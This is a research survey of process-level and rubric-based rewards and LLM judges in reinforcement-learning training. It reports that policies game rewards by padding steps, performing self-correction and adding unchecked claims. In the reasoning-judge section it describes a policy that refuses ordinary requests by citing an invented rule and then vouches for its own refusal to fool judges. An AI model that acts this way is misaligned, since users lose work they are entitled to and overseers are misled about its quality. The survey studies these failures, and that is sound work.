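Estimates of how often solutions with right answers contain bad steps vary widely. In *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025), Claude found flawed reasoning in 26% of the right answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), an AI judge found at least one wrong step in 194 of 388 solutions with right answers. But *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that such cases are extremely rare on MATH500. Problem difficulty probably explains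 part of the disagreement, since in ProcessBench, experts found far more right answers with flawed steps on olympiad problems than on easier ones. The AI judges may also differ in how strict they are.

### Counting the process reward only when the answer is right

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models to write programs in *ReCode*, using the reward

reward = format + outcome + (outcome × process)

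The format term is 1 if the reply has the required layout. The outcome is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. The process term is a reward model's score, from 0 to 1, for the reasoning that precedes the program. Multiplying this score by the outcome makes it count only if the program passes every test.

The table applies this to four invented solutions to one problem. It omits the format term, which is the same for all four.

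| Solution | Process score | Outcome only | Process score added | Process score gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and right | 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Lucky and right | 0.3 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Well written but wrong | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Muddled and wrong | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| **Average** | | 0.5 | 1.075 | 0.8 |

Fan and colleagues train with GRPO, a common method that compares each solution's reward with the average for the same problem and reinforces the solutions above it. The well-written wrong solution is only 0.175 below the average with simple addition, but 0.8 below with the gate. The difference matters most when every attempt at a problem is wrong. Addition then puts the best-written attempt above the average, so training reinforces it, whereas the gate gives all the attempts the same reward, so the policy learns nothing from them.

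The gate does much less to discourage the lucky solution. That solution's reward is still 0.5 above the average, the same as with an outcome reward alone, so training still reinforces it. Its reward would fall below the average only if most of the other attempts were right and had better process scores. The gate therefore favours sound reasoning mainly on problems that the policy can already solve.

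The reward model that produced the process score was not very accurate. It learned from pairs in which a larger model had improved or damaged a piece of reasoning. On 219 human-checked pairs of sound and flawed reasoning, it picked the sound reasoning 62.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Even so, the gated reward helped. Across four programming benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B averaged 50.4% before training, 54.9% after training on outcomes and 58.5% with the gated process reward. On three mathematics sets, another policy scored 48.0% with outcome rewards alone and 51.5% with the gated reward. These scores were based on tests and known answers, so the gains can't come from exploiting the reward model. When Fan and colleagues removed the gate and simply added the process score, that score rose almost to its maximum within 50 updates, while the programs stopped improving.

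Better programs don't prove that the reasoning became sounder. Fan and colleagues illustrate better reasoning by comparing two examples, but they use the reward model from training, which is not an independent measure. Their policy wrote 23% fewer tokens than the one trained on outcomes, so it had not learned to pad its reasoning.

### Filtering solutions instead of scoring them

Ye and colleagues keep the PRM's scores out of the reward altogether. Their method, PROF, works in four steps:

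1. The policy writes more solutions to each problem than training needs.
2. A check of the final answers separates right solutions from wrong ones.
3. PROF averages the PRM's step scores for each solution. It discards the right solutions with the lowest averages, and discards wrong solutions either at random or starting with the highest averages. It keeps the numbers of right and wrong solutions as equal as possible.
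4. The policy trains on the remaining solutions, with a reward for the final answer only.

If PROF kept two of the four invented solutions and used the scores for both groups, it would keep the correct solution with sound reasoning and the wrong one with muddled reasoning. The lucky solution would receive no reward, an outcome the gate can't produce here. The well-written wrong solution would receive neither a penalty nor a reward.

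The filter is imprecise. When it discarded the lower-scoring half of the right answers, it removed 66% of those whose reasoning Claude had found to be flawed. Discarding half at random would have removed about 50%. The share of right answers with flawed reasoning therefore fell only from 26% to about 18%.

The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks after training.

| Policy | Outcome reward | PRM score added | PROF, wrong solutions discarded at random | PROF, scores used for both groups |
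|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

Every policy trained with the PRM's score added to the reward was less accurate than its counterpart trained on outcomes alone. Ye and colleagues found that the policies trained with the added score learned to write wordy, repetitive steps that raised their average score. PROF avoided this, although using the scores for both groups hurt the Llama policy. The PRM was built for text from Qwen models, so its scores may have been less reliable for the Llama policy's text.

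Ye and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.6, which played no part in the reward, look for flaws in right answers after training. It found them in 8% of the answers from the policy trained on outcomes and 6% of those from the PROF policy, compared with 26% for the untrained model. If the samples are comparable, most of the improvement came from ordinary outcome training.

### Rubrics written for a single problem

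A PRM applies the same general standard to every problem, whereas a rubric can list the steps that a particular problem needs. In an example from Xie and colleagues, x + 1/y = 3 and y + 1/x = 4, and the task is to find xy + 1/(xy). Three items check that the solution multiplies the equations to get 12, expands the product to xy + 2 + 1/(xy), and subtracts 2 to get 10. A "pitfall" item deducts credit for forgetting the 2, and a "bonus" item rewards finding the result without solving for x and y. A solution that jumps straight to 10 should therefore miss most of the credit for the steps.

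Mang and colleagues used rubrics like this as the whole reward. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric for each of about 9,000 problems, leaving out those it answered incorrectly. A small reward model then scored each solution from 0 to 10 against the rubric. The scores were informative but far from perfect. Among solutions with the right answer, 98% of those scoring 0 had flawed reasoning, but so did 18% of those scoring 10.

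They counted an AIME 2024 problem as solved if at least one of 1,024 attempts had a right answer and valid reasoning. The share of problems solved was 26.7% after outcome training and 62.6% after rubric training. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50 in their sample of flawed solutions. Minor errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which they attribute to more detailed working.

Gemini both supplied the rubrics and judged which reasoning was valid, so the test is not fully independent. Human reviewers agreed well with its judgments and found no sign that it favored the rubric-trained policy. But with 1,024 attempts per problem, a single mistaken approval would count a problem as solved. The figures without Gemini's check are safer evidence, and they also rose, from 57.9% to 83.9%.

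The rubric-trained policy wrote longer solutions. Mang and colleagues argue that it was not exploiting a preference for length, because longer solutions were less likely to be correct. But a policy that earned reward by padding wrong solutions would show the same pattern. It would be more useful to compare length and reward among equally good solutions.

### Giving each step its own rubric score

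A single rubric score for a whole solution still rewards bad steps along with good ones. In a sample from Xie and colleagues, 18% of the steps in solutions with right answers were wrong, and half of the steps in solutions with wrong answers were correct. Their method, SRaR, has an AI judge match each rubric item to a step. SRaR then compares that step's score with the scores for the same step number in other attempts, and adds the result to the usual outcome signal for that step only.

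| Training of Qwen3-8B | Average accuracy, six mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 53.4% |
| Outcome reward (DAPO, a variant of GRPO) | 67.3% |
| One rubric score for the whole solution | 69.0% |
| Rubric score for each step | 72.5% |

Training on whole-solution rubric scores raised the average number of self-correction phrases, such as second thoughts about a step, from 0.9 to 25.4 per response on AIME 2025 problems, compared with 14.8 after training on step scores. Xie and colleagues describe this as reward hacking, in which the policy displays effort that the rubric rewards. The share of responses stuck in repetitive loops fell from 57% before training to 48% with whole-solution scores and 27% with step scores, so rubrics did not create the looping.

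The paper also reports that "faithful reasoning" on AIME 2025 rose from 34.5% to 46.7%. This is the share of all solutions that have a right answer and no wrong step, so it rises whenever the policy gets more answers right. Among solutions with right answers, 2 of 12 had a wrong step with whole-solution scores, and none of 14 did with step scores.

Xie and colleagues' formula adds the rubric signal to wrong solutions as well as right ones, so a step that only appears to satisfy a rubric item can still earn credit. They say that keeping the outcome and rubric signals separate stops a policy from gaining by gaming the rubric, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. Adding the rubric signal to wrong solutions also rewards the correct steps in them, so the method gives up some of the gate's protection to learn from partial progress.

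### Meeting the wording without the substance

Rubrics are most useful in fields such as medicine, where a good answer can take many forms. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tested how well they work there by training Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions. During training, one AI judge decided which rubric items each answer met. A separate panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the same items.

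The researchers looked at items that the training judge had newly begun to credit and measured how many the whole panel rejected.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39% → 65% during training | 63% → 75% during training |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Some of the rise with GPT-4o-mini may occur because chance errors make up more of the new credit once real improvement slows. But the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini also got worse on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, losing a quarter of its gain in later training, while the policy trained with the stronger judge kept improving.

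The mistaken credit took three forms in roughly equal shares. In the first, the answer supplied only some of what an item asked for. For example, an item might require a drug's dose and the reason for it, and the judge would accept the dose alone. In the second, the judge inferred a claim that the answer never made. In the third, the answer mentioned the right topic but not the required point. The stronger judge made far fewer mistakes, but in similar proportions.

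A better judge does not fix a rubric that omits something important. Even with the stronger judge, graders that used the rubric preferred the trained policy's answers, while graders without it preferred the untrained model's. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Most rubric items rewarded an answer for including some content, so adding claims was a good way to earn points even if some were false.

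*Rubric Dropout* tries to reduce the reward for such habits by leaving out a random part of the rubric at each update. A policy that opens every answer with a neat summary then won't always get credit for being well organized. This should help against templates that satisfy a few particular items, but it can't add items that the full rubric lacks.

### Judges that reason before they score

Reasoning makes judges more accurate on fixed sets of answers. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), at Meta and Yale, tested whether it also makes them safer to use as a training reward. They treated gpt-oss-120b as a "gold-standard" judge and had it score about 164,000 answers to general requests on a scale from 0 to 9. They then trained smaller Qwen3 models as judges on these scores. Some learned to give a score immediately, while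 others also learned from the gold-standard judge's written reasoning. Finally, they trained three policies against the small judges and had the gold-standard judge score the results.

Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge eventually hacked the reward. Its score from the small judge approached the maximum while its score from the gold-standard judge fell. Larger judges only delayed this. Policies trained with reasoning judges also kept improving by the gold-standard judge's scores. The judges' accuracy on fixed answers did not predict this difference, since a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with the gold standard slightly better than a 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement).

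The apparent success was another kind of reward hacking. The researchers read the Llama-3.1-8B policy's outputs and found that it refused ordinary requests by citing an invented rule, then added text vouching for the refusal. It did this consistently across more than 100 examples. The gold-standard judge gave these outputs high scores, and rewriting its prompt to warn against them did not help.

The outputs also misled a different judge, GPT-4.1, on the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark. This small policy beat the comparison model there about 90% of the time and ranked above Gemini 2.5. The two Qwen policies did not do as well. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists self-praise as a known exploit, along with sycophancy and wordiness. Self-praise also resembles the comments that made code judges more lenient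 by calling a program correct.

Further tests suggest that the small judges had inherited the gold-standard judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning. Judges trained to reason without seeing the gold-standard judge's reasoning produced ordinary reward hacking, in which only their own scores rose. So did non-reasoning judges using rubrics the gold-standard judge had written. Judges that reasoned at greater length led to higher gold-standard scores, but given the Llama result, those scores can't be taken as evidence of better answers.

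Commit-first judging would reject such a refusal on a mathematics problem because the refusal contains no result to match. When a reasoning judge has no result to compare, it can still reason about the policy's own claims.

### Judges that are right for the wrong reasons

A judge choosing between two answers can be right half the time by guessing, so a correct verdict is weak evidence that the judge's reasons are sound. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* found that models often chose the right answer but gave a flawed critique. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* by comparing a judge's reasons with those of human experts.

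In one case, the task was to write advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The experts preferred the second response, partly because the first exceeded the limit and never named the product. OpenAI's o3 identified both problems. The smaller o3-mini also chose the second response, but its reasons were the emojis and a heading stating that the advertisements were under 100 characters. It gave none of the experts' four reasons, while o3 gave three.

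Wang and colleagues call the share of expert reasons that a judge recovers "rationale consistency". Even the best models scored only about 0.4. That may understate their quality, because a judge can have a good reason that the experts did not mention. The researchers then trained judges with

reward = match with the experts' reasons × correct verdict

This method also gates the reward, but for the judge instead of the policy. The judge earns no reward for a correct verdict with unrelated reasons or for a wrong verdict with good reasons.

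| Qwen3-30B as judge | Verdicts only | Verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on RM-Bench | 84.9% | 87.1% |
| Accuracy on JudgeBench | 75.7% | 82.0% |
| Rationale consistency (0.25 before training) | 0.21 | 0.37 |

Training judges on verdicts alone made their reasons worse. They praised one answer without comparing it to the other in 62% of their reasons, up from 18%, and cited style more often. Rewarding both verdicts and reasons almost eliminated one-sided praise. Both rewards were necessary, because judges trained only on reasons gave verdicts that contradicted their reasons.

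JudgeBench has right and wrong answers, so the judges' gain on it is good evidence that they improved. The evidence that they make better training rewards is weaker. A policy trained with the new judge scored 69% on Arena-Hard's creative writing, compared with 62% for one trained with the verdict-only judge. But an AI judge scores that benchmark, and the Llama policy's refusals did very well on it, so people would need to read the outputs to confirm the gain.

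### Where the reward has nothing to check against

The table compares what connects each reward to correctness and how the researchers measured the gains.

| Reward | What it is tied to | Measure of the final result | Measure of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated process reward | Tests or known answers | Tests and known answers | The training reward model |
| PROF | Known answers | Known answers | Claude, not used in training |
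| Rubric for the whole solution (Mang and colleagues) | Gemini's rubrics | Known answers | Gemini, with human checks |
| Rubric for each step | Known answers and rubrics | Known answers | A separate AI judge, few cases |
| Medical and science rubrics | The rubric alone | Three other AI judges, HealthBench | Not measured separately |
| Reasoning judge | Another judge's scores | AI judges, which the policy misled | Not measured |
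| Judge trained on reasons | Experts' verdicts and reasons | Known answers for the judge, an AI judge for the policy | Match with experts' reasons |

The clearest gains are in mathematics and programming, where a policy can't raise its test score by sounding better. Even there, the evidence that answers become more accurate is much stronger than the evidence that reasoning steps become more correct, which still depends mostly on AI judges.

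Open-ended tasks have no single result that step rewards can depend on, though parts of them can be checked. A program can count the characters in an advertisement, and a medical claim can be compared with a reliable source. Whether the advertisement is persuasive or the medical advice suits the patient is still a matter of judgment. In the medical and science experiments, strong AI judges that used the rubric disagreed with those that didn't about whether training had improved the answers. A blind comparison by doctors and scientists could show which group was right, but adding more judges of the same kind would not.
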